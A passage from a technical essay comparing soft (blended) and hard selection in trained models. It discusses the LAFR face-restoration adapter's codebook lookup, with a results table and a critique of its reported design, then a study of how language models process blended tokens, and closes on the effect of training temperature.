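In the second case, *LAFR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores blurred or damaged photographs of faces with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. These photographs produce encodings unlike those the generator was trained on. A small adapter therefore summarizes each encoding as 256 numbers, looks up a similar entry in a codebook of 1,024, and expands the result into a new starting point for the generator.

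During training, the lookup returns a soft mixture of all the entries, with negative squared distances as logits and a temperature of 0.07. At inference, the adapter uses only the nearest entry. Li and colleagues tested both versions on the same trained model.

| Measure | Hard lookup | Soft lookup |
|---|---|---|
| FID (distance from the statistics of real images, lower is better) | 17.66 | 17.94 |
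| Perceptual error (lower is better) | 0.2671 | 0.2705 |
| Similarity to the true face (higher is better) | 0.686 | 0.681 |

Hard lookup was slightly better on all three measures, but an FID difference of 0.28 in one trained model is weak evidence that it is better in general. FID varied from 17.39 to 18.45 when Li and colleagues trained on three different random sets of 600 photographs. Their explanation for hard lookup's advantage is that a blend can fall between typical appearances, where no real face lies, while a single entry represents one typical appearance.

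The description of the system is also hard to reconcile with its results. According to Li and colleagues, the adapter retrieves one entry per photograph, which would allow only 1,024 starting points. They argue that the generator adds the individual detail, but a starting point shared by two people contains nothing to distinguish them. Elsewhere they report that a single face uses 245 distinct entries. The system may therefore make many selections per image, and it is unclear how many selections the comparison of hard and soft lookup covers.

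### What the harmless cases share

In both systems, the blend probably has much the same effect as its leading component. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in language models over almost a million reasoning steps. They gave a model the blend, the most probable token alone, or the second most probable token alone, and compared its next-token predictions. The blend and the top token led to nearly identical predictions, while the second token often led to completely different ones.

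Many blends have one dominant token, so Wu and colleagues also built blends with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 from tokens that led to different continuations. The first two or three layers represented both continuations, but later layers increasingly favoured the continuation of the token weighted 0.6. The model had learned from ordinary tokens, so language models can tolerate blends in this way before any training on them.

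In LAFR, the low temperature probably keeps most blends close to a single entry. An entry whose squared distance exceeds the nearest entry's by 0.5 gets less than a thousandth of the nearest entry's weight. The generator is also very sensitive to its starting point. For one face, moving that point a quarter of the way back to the uncorrected encoding raised the perceptual error from 0.373 to 0.758. The switch to hard selection would probably have had a larger effect if blends often differed much from the selected entries.

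The components in both systems were also usable on their own from the start. The language models had already learned to process single tokens before Butt and colleagues trained them on blends for 4,000 steps, and Li and colleagues initialized the codebook with summaries of real training photographs. But in a DARTS supernet, the operations learn together from the beginning, and their mixture weights are still nearly equal when the search ends. This may be why hard selection hurts performance so much there.

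The way a soft model is trained affects the hard model even when switching from soft to hard lookup is harmless. Raising LAFR's training temperature from 0.07 to 0.20 worsened its FID from 17.66 to 19.10, an increase about five times the difference between hard and soft lookup. Lowering the temperature from 0.07 to 0.03 also worsened FID, to 18.40, which Li and colleagues attribute to unstable gradients.
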